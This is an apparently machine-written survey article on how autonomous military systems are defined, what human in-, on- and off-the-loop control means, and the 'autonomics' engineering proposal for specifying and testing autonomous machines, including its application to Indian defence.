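# Autonomics and Human Control of Autonomous Military Systems

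## What counts as autonomy in a military system

Autonomous military systems are machines that sense their surroundings and act on what they sense without a person directing each step. Armed forces use or are developing them in the air, on land and at sea, for jobs ranging from carrying supplies to destroying targets. Autonomics is a proposed engineering discipline for specifying, testing and building such systems so that people have good reason to trust them. The computer scientists David Harel, Assaf Marron and Joseph Sifakis proposed it for civilian machines in 2019 and 2020, and Rahul Verma, a retired Indian naval officer, has since applied it to defence.

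Whether the proposal could work for weapons depends partly on what people mean by "autonomous", which varies. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, still found no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. A United Nations expert group settled on a working definition that September, but it leaves much unresolved.

### Automatic, remote and autonomous

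Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026), in *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, distinguish three terms that military briefings tend to conflate. An automatic system responds to a defined input in a way its designers fixed beforehand. A proximity fuse, which detonates a shell once it comes close enough to an object, is automatic. A remote system leaves the decisions to a person at a distance. Joyce (2025), in *Beyond the buzzwords*, explains that the MQ-9A Reaper drone is remote because its pilot makes the decisions over a satellite link. An autonomous system interprets its surroundings and chooses its own actions to achieve a goal, including actions that nobody programmed. An uncrewed patrol boat that plans its own route around unexpected shipping would be autonomous.

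A single aircraft can combine automatic, autonomous and remote functions. A drone might fly to its patrol area along preset waypoints, which is automatic. When a storm blocks the way, its software plans a new route, which is autonomous. A person at a ground station then aims and releases the weapon, so the strike is remote. Annett and colleagues warn that a single label for such an aircraft can mislead. A commander who hears "autonomous" may count on the drone under jamming when it needs its radio link, and one who hears "remotely operated" may not expect it to choose a target. They want military documents to state which subsystems are automatic, remote or autonomous instead of labelling the whole platform.

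Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) had reached much the same view in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, after building a dataset of 381 military systems for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They found autonomy in movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation between machines and the monitoring of a machine's own condition. Because autonomous navigation raises few legal or ethical problems while autonomous targeting raises many, a single score for the whole machine would obscure the difference. They also warn that the border between "automated" and "autonomous" is hard to measure and disputed among experts, some of whom regard an autonomous system as just a more complicated automated one.

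### The autonomous weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means using force against it. The wording follows the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons. Scharre (2023) annotates the directive's 2023 text line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Only autonomy in selecting and engaging targets counts, so a missile that finds its own way to a building that an officer chose is not an autonomous weapon.

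The definition also doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. The Phalanx and the Goalkeeper are naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Engineers developed them in the 1970s, and Schraagen points out in *Bounded Autonomy* that they use no artificial intelligence. The crew sets limits on values such as a target's speed and angle of approach and switches the gun on. The gun then fires at anything within those limits. Annett and colleagues would class such guns as automatic, since they list automated missile-defence interceptors in that category, but under the US definition they are autonomous weapons. Both usages are reasonable, since the first is based on how a machine arrives at its actions and the second on who picks the target.

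Some definitions are much more demanding. The British defence ministry's 2017 definition, which Boulanin and Verbruggen reproduce, requires a system that can understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action from several alternatives. Taddeo and Blanchard's 2022 academic definition, one of several that Schraagen reviews, requires a weapon that can change its own internal states to reach a goal. Schraagen objects that no current weapon would meet these definitions, and that commanders would refuse any future weapon that did because they could not predict its behaviour. A ban based on such a definition would not cover any weapon that armies now have.

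The United Nations group working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms, set a lower threshold. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded on the last day of the September 2026 session that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or primary function, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on either. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

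The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had urged states not to narrow the draft definition, and its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the definition as workable. Some disagreements remained. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* (September 2025) records a decade-long dispute over the word "lethal", which China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States, among others, wanted to keep.

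### In, on and off the loop

A second set of terms describes the person's role. Suppose an armed drone is circling over a road, and its software classifies a parked truck as a missile launcher.

With a person *in* the loop, the drone sends the image to an operator and waits. The operator looks at it, may ask for another pass, and then approves or refuses the strike. If the operator is busy or the link drops, the drone does not strike the truck.

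With a person *on* the loop, the drone alerts the operator that it is about to attack, and it attacks unless the operator stops it. If the operator is too busy to respond, the attack goes ahead, whereas it would not with a person *in* the loop.

When the person is *off* the loop (many writers say "out of the loop"), nobody can step in. The operator launches the drone with a search area and a description of missile launchers, and learns about the truck afterwards or never.

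According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the first arrangement roughly matches what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, and the second an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In US usage, a weapon with a person on the loop therefore counts as autonomous even though the operator can override it.

The same hardware can often run in more than one of these ways. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each target. The drone is not an autonomous weapon if judged by how its users reportedly run it, but it probably is under the United Nations chair's reading, which depends only on capability, provided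 that its software would let it attack without approval.

Writers who use terms like "human-on-the-loop" also need to say which function they mean. Joyce applies this term to the Australian MQ-28A Ghost Bat, a drone that flies alongside crewed jets, and adds that the drone cannot yet make lethal decisions independently. Both statements can be true if a mission commander supervises the flying and sensing while a person still decides every shot.

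Few cases of weapons operating off the loop are confirmed, and footage of a strike rarely shows whether a person triggered it. Schraagen names the Israeli Harpy and possibly Ukraine's Saker Scout drone. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya without a data link, but the manufacturer disputes that they acted autonomously. Just Security relies on Ukrainian intelligence for its account of Russia's V2U, which can reportedly find and strike targets without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), is inconsistent, stating both that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

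### Bounded autonomy

Schraagen argues that machine autonomy is always bounded, so no existing weapon has the unlimited freedom that "off the loop" can suggest. The argument draws on Herbert Simon, who held that people reason well only inside simplified models of the world, because the real one is too complicated for any mind. In Schraagen's view, a machine likewise acts autonomously only inside the simplified model it works from, which is very small compared with the variety of real environments.

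Schraagen distinguishes two kinds of autonomy in weapons. "Platform autonomy" is the machine's capacity to select and engage targets on its own. "Mission autonomy" is a confusing name, because it refers to the decisions people make about what the machine should do and within which constraints. Hundreds of people, including planners, lawyers, programmers and testers, may share in those decisions, which limit what the platform does later. On this account, a guided missile and a munition that hunts for its own target differ only in how tightly those decisions limit them. In a 2012 passage that Boulanin and Verbruggen quote, the US Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, similarly wrote that there are no fully autonomous weapons just as there are no fully autonomous sailors.

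Eggert, who contributed to the same book as Schraagen, objects that control before a weapon is activated does not show that people can do without control afterwards. Someone may program a weapon to attack enemy combatants, but the machine later selects the individual target, perhaps for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Schraagen replies that such a gap between intention and behaviour would mean the testing had failed, and that commanders should not use the weapon.

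This reply relies heavily on testing, and Schraagen gives reasons to doubt that testing is adequate. The same chapter argues that AI-equipped drones tested in peacetime are not robust enough for war, and that surprise is ever-present. People do set the bounds of every current weapon, as the claim says, but those bounds may no longer be the right ones an hour after launch.

### Testing the definitions

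A proximity fuse is easy to classify as not autonomous, because the gunner chooses the target by aiming and the fuse only times the burst. The US directive excludes unguided munitions, and the United Nations wording does not apply because the fuse does not identify or select targets.

Landmines are harder to classify. Boulanin and Verbruggen reduce a mine to one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values. Nobody aims a mine at a particular person or vehicle, so in a limited sense the mine does select its victim. The US directive lists mines as an exception, but this is a decision about scope that the definition does not require.

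The Harpy, which has existed since the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An operator launches it towards a region, where it searches for radar emissions that match its criteria and dives into the source. Just Security calls it arguably autonomous under the US definition, because the operator chooses a kind of target and the Harpy selects the specific radar. The 2023 revision of the US directive strengthened that reading. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks, and the revision made explicit that a general class of targets is not such a group. Scharre, who led the drafting of the original directive in 2012, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text. The United Nations chair made the same distinction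 in September 2026. The Harpy does not meet the more demanding definitions of autonomy, because it does not learn or set goals.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how it is used. The directive treats some homing munitions as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that the seeker will most likely find only the target they chose. Sending a Harpy after the only radar a commander knows of in a valley comes close to that description. Just Security describes a contrasting case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a scout saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is no longer clear that anyone selected those targets.

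The last case is a program with no warhead of its own, which combines drone video with other intelligence and ranks vehicles to strike. An officer accepts the first entry, and a crew fires a missile at it. The missile is at most semi-autonomous. The program on its own seems to fall outside the US directive, which applies only to weapon systems. The United Nations text refers to weapons and technological components in functional combination, so it could cover software connected to a launcher, but the officer's approval is a human intervention and excludes this arrangement. Under both definitions, the classification is the same whether the officer examined the recommendation or only clicked to accept it.

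### Whether targeting software is a weapon

In their CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover anything that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is a program that gives munitions their orders. They argue that the directive's test is functional, based on whether a system can select and engage targets without an operator, and does not require wings or explosives. In their view, people apply the test to drones and munitions out of habit, even though the software that directs these weapons increasingly chooses what to strike.

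Bondar and Mande draw their evidence mostly from Ukraine, where by their figures drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions and the army operates around 400 types of them. A program called Delta connects these drones. It began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now handles airspace, identification of friend and foe, and video with AI analysis. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a permanent program in March 2026. Bondar and Mande warn that if regulators look only at the drone, the software layer where the lethal decision happens will escape the testing and accountability that apply to the drone. They still urge the United States to build such software faster.

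The proposal's scope is a problem. As worded, the new definition covers only software that selects and engages targets without a person, which CSIS expects "soon" but does not report as current practice. It would exclude software that armies use today, such as Delta and Maven, because officers approve the strikes. But the paper also proposes that the directive cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That much broader wording would include the ranking program in the last test case and perhaps a route planner for ammunition trucks, and it would classify much of the software in a modern headquarters as a weapon.

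Just Security also says it is unclear where AI that plans strikes or advises on them belongs in the Pentagon's categories. It recommends settling this in the next revision of the directive without a new definition, which is a smaller change.

Schraagen's account gives the CSIS position some unexpected support. If people control a weapon mainly through the choices they make before launch, then software that takes over those choices weakens human control more than a smarter drone would. An officer who approves forty machine-ranked targets in an hour is still in the loop for each one, but by then the program has largely set the limits on the missile.

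## Autonomics as a proposed engineering discipline

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020) argue in *Autonomics* that engineers do not know how to test machines that choose their own actions, even the civilian ones they had in mind. Verma later applied their idea to defence. Schraagen's reply to Eggert, that testing should catch any gap between intention and behaviour, depends on engineers knowing how to test such machines.

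Harel and colleagues open with the example of a robot that parks cars. A customer could reasonably ask whether it would notice a child left in the car or a dog underneath it, what it would do next, and how it would react to someone chasing it and shouting. Its makers could add a sensor for the dog and a test for the shouting, but other surprises would follow, because new kinds of objects keep appearing and the number of ways known ones can combine grows exponentially. Engineers therefore have to reassure customers and regulators about situations nobody has thought of yet, and Harel and colleagues argue that extra sensors and longer lists of tests cannot provide that reassurance.

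### A public foundation

Autonomics would have a common foundation that researchers and engineers would build in public and control as a community. It would include recommended methods, pointers to tools, open-source examples and reliable ways for developers to choose between competing designs. Work would start with the most urgent problems, since an attempt to rewrite all of systems engineering would seem unmanageably large.

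The case for doing this in public comes mostly from self-driving cars. Because standards are lacking, some authorities let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Manufacturers often publish only part of their evidence, such as the distance driven, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests covered enough or whether anyone independent reviewed them. A company can also update the software in all its cars at once, which may fix or spread a fault worldwide.

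Harel and colleagues do not say who would run or pay for the foundation, or why companies would hand over their test data. Their position paper has no experiments, so its value depends on how well it describes the problems and whether its remedies look workable.

### One delivery vehicle, five functions

Under the proposed definition, a machine behaves autonomously if it carries out five functions with little or no intervention from people or other systems. The running example is a vehicle that delivers packages around a factory and its yard. In one scenario, it has to take an urgent load of chemicals across the yard.

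*Perception* turns raw signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into usable information. The vehicle's software labels one patch of the image as a forklift and another as a person. It cannot label a third, which is a sheet of plastic blowing across the ground.

*Model update* adds these findings to a running model of the yard. The software records the forklift's position and speed and the person's position near the stop sign, then revises them as the two move. Every later decision relies on this model, so a mistake in it affects them all.

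*Goal management* selects the goals that matter at the moment. The vehicle must deliver on time, avoid hitting anyone and obey stop signs, and these goals can conflict. Harel and colleagues imagine a plant owner who would let the vehicle roll carefully past a stop sign when a delivery is urgent, and a manufacturer who has programmed it to always stop, to limit the manufacturer's liability. The software can rank the goals, look for a compromise, keep several plans open for a while or ask a person.

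*Planning* works out a sequence of commands that serves the chosen goals. Here the vehicle might slow down, stop at the line, let the forklift pass and steer around the plastic.

*Self-adaptation* adjusts goals and planning over time. In the short term, the vehicle may find its way around an unfamiliar obstacle by trial and error. Over a longer period, it may reassess its full record of successes and failures. In the proposal's most extreme hypothetical example, a car finds out that an important user cannot travel and arranges by itself to fetch people to that user or set up a teleconference. The proposal does not settle when such freedom should end and a person should step in. That question can hardly be left open for weapons, since Schraagen expects commanders to refuse any weapon that can change its own internal states.

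The definition treats each function separately, so people can keep some functions and give the rest to the machine. For example, an operator might set every goal while the machine perceives and plans. That description is more exact than "on the loop".

The model goes back to Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems* (2018), which has "reflection" instead of model update. In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) changed self-adaptation to "knowledge management" and described the model as a cycle, which might have to repeat about every tenth of a second for safe driving. They add that thermostats and lifts need none of the five functions because these devices pursue very simple goals by fixed rules. The Phalanx naval gun would probably also count as automated on this view.

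### Autonomic computing

The name is easily confused with "autonomic computing", a term IBM coined in 2001, as Harel and Marron note in *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (2021), a shorter version of the proposal they wrote with Sifakis. IBM wanted computer systems to configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves through a repeating control loop, for instance by moving work off a failing server before an administrator notices.

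Harel and colleagues object that such a loop is not enough for a machine that must move around and behave correctly in the open world. The design in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) still includes a module that monitors the machine's own battery, sensors and software and sets a new goal, such as recharging, when something runs low. Self-management in IBM's sense is therefore one part of an autonomous machine, and the other parts deal with the outside world.

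### Specifying behaviour nobody foresaw

Ordinary engineering starts from written requirements. An engineer can specify that a switch must turn off at 80 degrees, build the switch and check it. For larger products, standards such as ISO 26262 for road vehicle safety assume that engineers break the requirements down into properties of each component, then test from the components up to the whole. Sifakis and Harel point out that this works only if the requirements are known and clear at the start.

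Even a floor-cleaning robot is hard to specify fully in advance. Harel and colleagues ask whether its specification should describe actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or results (what the floor should look like afterwards). None of these covers the lamp that the robot must unplug or the vase that it might break. Where goals conflict, they doubt that anyone could prescribe in advance what a machine should do in every case with major human or business risks. Some requirements become clear only when the machine is running. For example, an automatic cart may repeat its path so precisely that it wears down the grass.

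Their main proposal is to build an ontology for each field of use, meaning a structured vocabulary of objects, their properties, what they do and what a machine can do with them. If the delivery vehicle meets an object it cannot classify, it could send a picture to a server, which would either identify the object, so that the vehicle's existing rules apply, or send back instructions. For conflicting goals, they suggest starting with weights and priorities and adding components that negotiate with one another while the machine runs. They also want a formal way to report behaviour that nobody had specified. Harel and Marron add that courts and engineers will need short, agreed accounts of what a machine did and why, because raw logs are too long and a person's summary may be biased.

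These proposals would make surprises rarer but would not eliminate them. The people who write an ontology still have to foresee the categories of objects, if not every object. The server helps only if it can identify what the vehicle could not, and only while the connection holds. People also have to make the difficult decisions behind the weights, such as how late a delivery must be before the vehicle may roll past a stop sign.

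### Analysing a machine among people

Engineers normally check software by running tests and measuring coverage, such as the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests execute. For critical parts, they may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property.

Neither proofs nor tests can cover the delivery vehicle as a whole. Proofs work for single components or greatly simplified models of the system. Tests can exercise every line of code and still miss the situation that matters, because most of the complexity is in the yard. The vehicle might splash somebody while crossing a puddle, startle a worker by rolling up silently, or get caught in a loose cable. People are especially hard to model, since many are neither users nor operators and the vehicle's owner has no control over them. They also adapt, and Harel, Marron and Sifakis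 (2019), in *Autonomics*, the preprint of the proposal, expected that people might take more liberties with a robot than with another person.

Several machines together can fail in ways that none of them would alone. In Sifakis and Harel's example, four driverless cars arrive at a four-way stop, each follows the right-of-way rule exactly, and all four wait for one another.

To analyse such systems, Harel and colleagues propose libraries of simulated environments, software that generates test scenarios automatically, and equipment that records what the machine perceived as well as what it did. They illustrate the need to record perception with a vehicle that drives between two posts barely further apart than its own width. An observer may conclude that the vehicle judged the gap correctly, when it actually misclassified one of the posts and got through anyway.

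Sifakis and Harel sketch a test bench of this kind. A scenario generator steers a simulator towards risky situations, and a monitor checks each run against formal rules. They note that many industrial simulators run on video-game software, which produces realistic images but was not designed to supply the exact facts a monitor needs, such as which car is waiting at which stop line.

Testing every scenario is impossible, so both papers propose metamorphic testing. Engineers test one scenario thoroughly and then extend the result to others that differ from it only slightly.

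Sifakis's later work gives reason to doubt this shortcut. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) rank tests by an exact definition of difficulty. Test case A is more critical than test case B if the existence of a safe manoeuvre in A implies that one exists in B. For example, when the tested car has to give way at a crossing, the hardest version has another car approaching at the speed limit and a stationary car blocking the road just beyond the crossing. The team measures how much distance the tested car needs to brake from a given speed and how quickly it can accelerate. From these figures they calculate starting positions in which a safe manoeuvre still exists, so that any crash is the autopilot's fault.

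Sifakis reports that driving software may get through a complex intersection and then fail at a simpler one. If success on hard cases does not carry over to easier ones, engineers have little reason to assume that it carries over between similar ones, and metamorphic testing loses much of its value for learned components.

Another current proposal concerns machines from different makers that must share the same space. Under *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026), a regulator would publish a few "seed" agents, and each developer would test against them without seeing anyone else's code. This resembles the shared public resource that Harel and colleagues called for. But passing a test against the seeds does not by itself make agents compatible with one another. The paper also establishes a minimum loss, because some agents that would be safe alongside future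 arrivals could not be identified by any test against the seeds alone.

### Combining written rules with learned components

Harel and colleagues call a component model-based if people wrote out its logic, and data-driven if its behaviour comes from examples or other observations. Engineers like to build products from parts whose role they understand, because they can then find a fault, repair it and predict what else the repair will affect. Neural networks are hard to break down this way, and it is unclear how to build a requirement into one. A programmer can write a rule that makes a car brake for an obstacle, but a network has to learn the rule from good and bad examples. Certification is also harder, because engineers cannot predict a learned component's behaviour from its design as they can with model-based methods.

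Sifakis and Harel consider neural networks the best technology available for perception, so doing without learned components is not realistic either. The 2020 paper therefore lists several ways to combine them with rule-based methods. In a pipeline, one method processes the data and passes its results to the other. Engineers can also divide the problem, so that a network reads the speed sign and a written rule keeps the vehicle below the limit. Rules can form a "protective wrapper" that confines a learned component to permitted decisions, an idea close to run-time assurance. Engineers can also build the complete solution both ways and combine the outputs by voting.

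It is not always obvious which method suits which task. Rules may be enough to keep a vehicle in its lane on a clean, well-marked road, while learning may work better on a road covered with sand. But some component has to detect whether the road is sandy, and engineers must also choose a method for that component.

By 2023 Sifakis and Harel favoured what they call hybrid design, which uses neural networks for perception and model-based modules for decisions. They divide the decisions by time scale. Avoiding a collision takes fractions of a second, and established control theory can usually handle it. Completing the trip takes longer and allows many strategies. Manoeuvres such as overtaking fall in between and are the hardest, because they are critical to safety and depend on what other drivers do. Engineers could verify each level separately, although Sifakis and Harel concede that a similar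 layered scheme from the US standards agency NIST may never have got beyond modest demonstrations.

Sifakis and Harel also propose "relative verification", in which engineers prove the model-based parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts work. That is a large assumption, and they themselves mention a case where it failed, in which an autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A correct rule for yellow lights would not have prevented that error. The proof would still be useful after an accident, because investigators could rule out the decision logic and concentrate on perception.

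### From proposal to research programme

Sifakis and Harel ended their 2023 paper by saying that autonomics would take time and effort to build. The agent model has since spread to other fields. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) applies it to telecommunications, again with the idea that software agents gradually replace human operators.

The latest restatement is Sifakis's paper of September 2026. Its central addition is an explicit knowledge base, which holds the machine's goals, rules and picture of the world in a form that engineers can inspect. They could then examine why a machine acted as well as what it did. Sifakis writes

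does(*x*, *a*) ∧ knows(*x*, ¬may(*x*, *a*))

for an agent *x* that performs an action *a* although its knowledge base records that the action is not permitted. Suppose that a driverless car runs a red light. If the formula holds, the car had the rule and gave something else priority, so engineers need to change its priorities. If the rule was missing, they need to add it. An observer at the roadside could not tell these cases apart.

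"Knows" means only that the entry is in the knowledge base. Sifakis acknowledges that the entry may be wrong and that an agent may not comply with it. If a learned component made the decision, the entry may also have had little to do with what happened. Sifakis describes assessing such properties as an open research problem and says that learned systems still have no meaningful measure of test coverage. Six years after the original proposal, researchers can describe the missing methods more precisely but have not produced most of them.

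### The case against end-to-end learning

In end-to-end learning, a single trained system turns sensor data into commands, with no hand-written modules in between. Sifakis and Harel reject this for critical systems because nobody can adequately explain or verify the result, an objection that would apply even if the system worked. In 2026, Sifakis also objected that such systems will not be able to do the work, calling it a technically unfounded gamble to expect reasoning to emerge from ever larger models.

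The objection about capability is weaker now than it was in 2023, when Sifakis and Harel cited poor progress in natural language analysis as a sign of how hard it would be for machines to match human situational awareness. By late 2026, general language models were controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model attempted every task five times for practice and kept only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so it could not just repeat what had worked in practice.

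Success rates on physical robots have risen quickly. The robotics company XDOF has two-armed robots attempt 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done before on this test. In Playground's index of robot-control systems, *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground follows, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months.

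One experiment suggests that the hand-written parts of a hybrid design can hold a capable model back. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared several ways of controlling a two-armed robot. On the harder of two tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 90 percent of attempts when it controlled the movements directly from camera images, while a classical control program succeeded in 30 percent. When the model could only choose from a set of predefined movements, it succeeded in 25 percent of attempts on the easier test. This evidence comes from one company's trial of one robot.

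The models in the Artificial Analysis test wrote code during practice and used it later. This code doesn't fit neatly into either of the categories that Harel and colleagues set up in 2020, model-based and data-driven. It is explicit, so engineers can read it and might even prove things about it, but no person designed it.

The objection about assurance holds up better. Neither the 41.2 percent on XDOF's tasks nor a perfect score in 100 trials would qualify a robot for dangerous work. A robot that fails in 3 percent of trials has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure. For safety-critical systems, Sifakis asks for failure rates of about 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. Engineers would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence by testing alone. Ten thousand robots running day and night would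 take almost three and a half years, and a major software update could make much of that evidence obsolete. In other critical systems, engineers can support such figures with mathematical models of how the system behaves, but no comparable model exists for a large neural network.

Not every machine has to meet that standard. A robot that drops one T-shirt in ten may be acceptable in a laundry, although Sifakis calls the argument that AI is "good enough" for some uses a dangerous lure. That argument becomes dangerous when a failure can kill somebody.

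Sifakis also argues that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence for a machine than for a person. A driving examiner assumes that a human candidate understands the rules, can read other drivers' intentions and will answer for mistakes. If software drives equally well, the examiner learns only that it can do so under test conditions. Examiners have long experience of what a pass predicts about a human driver and none with a newly released model, so a pass is better evidence about the human even though they never see the human's understanding directly.

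The hybrid design that autonomics prefers has not passed the test that end-to-end learning fails. Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end autopilots on their critical cases in simulation and found safety problems in all of them, including accidents and traffic violations. In earlier tests of four modular autopilots, which are closer to hybrid design, they also found accidents and traffic violations, along with software failures and blockages. Separate modules may make it easier to find the cause of a crash, but they did not prevent crashes in these tests.

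A better defence of autonomics is that, as Harel and colleagues wrote in the 2019 preprint, many of its challenges would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, including explanation and proofs of correctness. That seems right at least for specification. However capable a delivery vehicle became, somebody would still have to decide whether an urgent load of chemicals justifies passing a stop sign, and people would still have to agree on who makes that decision.

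Sifakis and Harel do not expect their own methods to close the gap either. They think engineers will probably never have the same confidence in autonomous systems as in aircraft, for which they give a figure of 10<sup>-9</sup> failures per hour of flight, unless somebody finds a new way of building autonomous systems. They advise limiting the ambition for total autonomy and dividing the work between people and machines, but warn that this division is also difficult. They call it "a very risky idea" to have a driver supervise a car's autopilot, because a person who suddenly has to take over needs enough time and information to understand what is going wrong.

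## Autonomics applied to defence

Military planners often plan for people to supervise weapons in much the same way that Sifakis and Harel consider too risky for a car's autopilot. In *From Sky To Strategy*, Verma describes a loitering munition that corrects its own course, updates its target's position and steers itself through the final approach while people oversee it "at the supervisory level". Verma wrote the article around the 2025 Dubai Airshow to argue that India should develop autonomics for its armed forces and set the standard for other countries.

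India's 2025 capability roadmap calls for 90 to 100 stealth combat drones for the army and 40 to 50 for the air force, which are meant to work with crewed aircraft and refuel autonomously in the air. The navy wants very large uncrewed submarines. In Verma's view, India is building these machines faster than it is developing ways to make them trustworthy. Autonomics would supply the missing methods and be to autonomy what aerodynamics is to flight. It is not yet that advanced, because nobody can calculate how a learned system will behave on an unfamiliar road the way an engineer can calculate a wing's lift before anyone flies it.

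### A convoy vehicle and a child's ball

Verma keeps the five functions and three challenges of the civilian proposal and adds military examples. In the main example, a child's ball rolls into the path of a convoy-protection vehicle on a crowded road at a military base. To handle such surprises, Verma adopts the ontology and server that Harel and colleagues proposed. A military ontology would also have to cover what counts as a "hostile act" and how to balance the force's safety against that of civilians. The server is a weak point because Verma expects some of these machines to operate where an enemy has cut their communications.

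If the vehicle stops for the ball, a tester who watches only its movements would record a success. But if the software labelled the ball a grenade, the vehicle stopped for the wrong reason, and the same mistake could have a much worse result another day. Verma wants test equipment that also records how the vehicle classified the ball, as Harel and colleagues had proposed for civilian machines. Such testing matters more for an armed vehicle than for a delivery cart, because it can do more harm when it acts on a wrong label.

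Verma also wants commanders to be able to change the rules of engagement during a mission. These rules state when a military may use force. For example, a commander who learns that refugees have entered a valley might forbid attacks on vehicles there. A drone over the valley would have to apply the new rule in flight, whereas a factory can take a cart out of service to update it.

Such changes make testing much harder. Rules with ten independent yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations and more than a million possible switches from one to another. If commanders could only make the rules stricter during a mission, about 58,000 switches would remain. Verma does not suggest that restriction, and commanders sometimes need to loosen the rules.

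Verma prefers the same hybrid design as Sifakis and Harel, which combines learned perception with human-written decision logic, because training alone cannot ensure that a machine follows the rules of engagement. A protective wrapper makes the machine fail safely when a learned component's confidence drops or its input looks unlike anything in its training data. The wrapper would not help if the software misidentified a ball as a grenade with high confidence.

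*Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026), from the British arms company BAE Systems, describes a similar design, in which a layer of fixed rules checks every proposed action against the rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographical boundaries. The company gives no test results for the design.

Verma also wants to validate groups of machines as a whole. In one scenario, a satellite detects suspicious activity at sea, a drone inspects it more closely, a destroyer combines the reports with radar data, and software recommends a loitering munition. The group could fail even if each machine passed its own tests. For example, the drone might correctly report that a boat is "probably" hostile, and the destroyer's software might record it simply as hostile.

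### Commercial interests and existing systems

Verma works as a technology scout for a large Indian multinational, which the author's note does not name. The article cites products from several Indian companies, including Bharat Forge's Omega drones, a cargo drone from Bharat Forge and Windracers, Tardid's Brainbox software and Sagar Defence's uncrewed boats, but gives no test results for any of them. Verma calls the coordination of written rules with machine learning the "secret sauce" in Brainbox, a description that fits poorly with the article's warning against opaque and proprietary foundations.

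Verma presents AkashTeer, an Indian air-defence system, as a working example of hybrid design that combines satellite images, radar and AI-directed drone swarms. Bishnoi, a serving Indian army major, and Bakshi, a retired colonel, describe it more modestly in *Emerging Threat Vectors* (2026) as a mobile command system that connects radars, communication units and missiles. They report that full deployment is due in 2027 and that its integration with the air force's own network has gaps. Neither account explains how engineers checked any learned components, so AkashTeer is weak evidence that the hybrid approach produces trustworthy systems.

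The Ghatak stealth drone, another of Verma's examples, is still in development. According to Bishnoi and Bakshi, a one-tonne demonstrator first flew in July 2022, but the 13-tonne aircraft faces problems with propulsion and integration. The delay may give engineers time to apply new methods before they settle the design.

### Earlier military uses of the word

Few writers use "autonomics" for military systems, and those who do mean different things by it. *Command and Control of Teams of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2012), from a US Navy laboratory, uses it for software that would help a commander direct a team of different uncrewed vehicles. This is close to IBM's meaning in "autonomic computing". The paper adapts Rainbow, a framework from Carnegie Mellon University that monitors a computer service and applies a prepared remedy when a measurement crosses a limit,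 such as starting another server when responses become too slow.

Lange and colleagues listed six tasks of a military commander: keeping decisions in line with the mission, following the situation, keeping the plan on schedule, enforcing procedure, responding to the enemy and reallocating forces. Rainbow was supposed to assist with all six at machine speed.

They tried a small part of this in simulation. Vehicles with a sensor range of 0.1 watched a square with sides of 1, and the goal was to detect anyone crossing it in a straight line with a probability of 0.8. If sensor coverage overlapped, Rainbow moved vehicles to reduce the overlap. If it did not overlap and detection was still too low, Rainbow activated another vehicle. The vehicles reached the goal by time step 150 without anyone steering them. But the simulation had no enemy who reacted, and the researchers left breakdowns and changes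 of goal by a human commander for later work. The result is therefore little evidence that a commander could safely change the rules of engagement during a mission.

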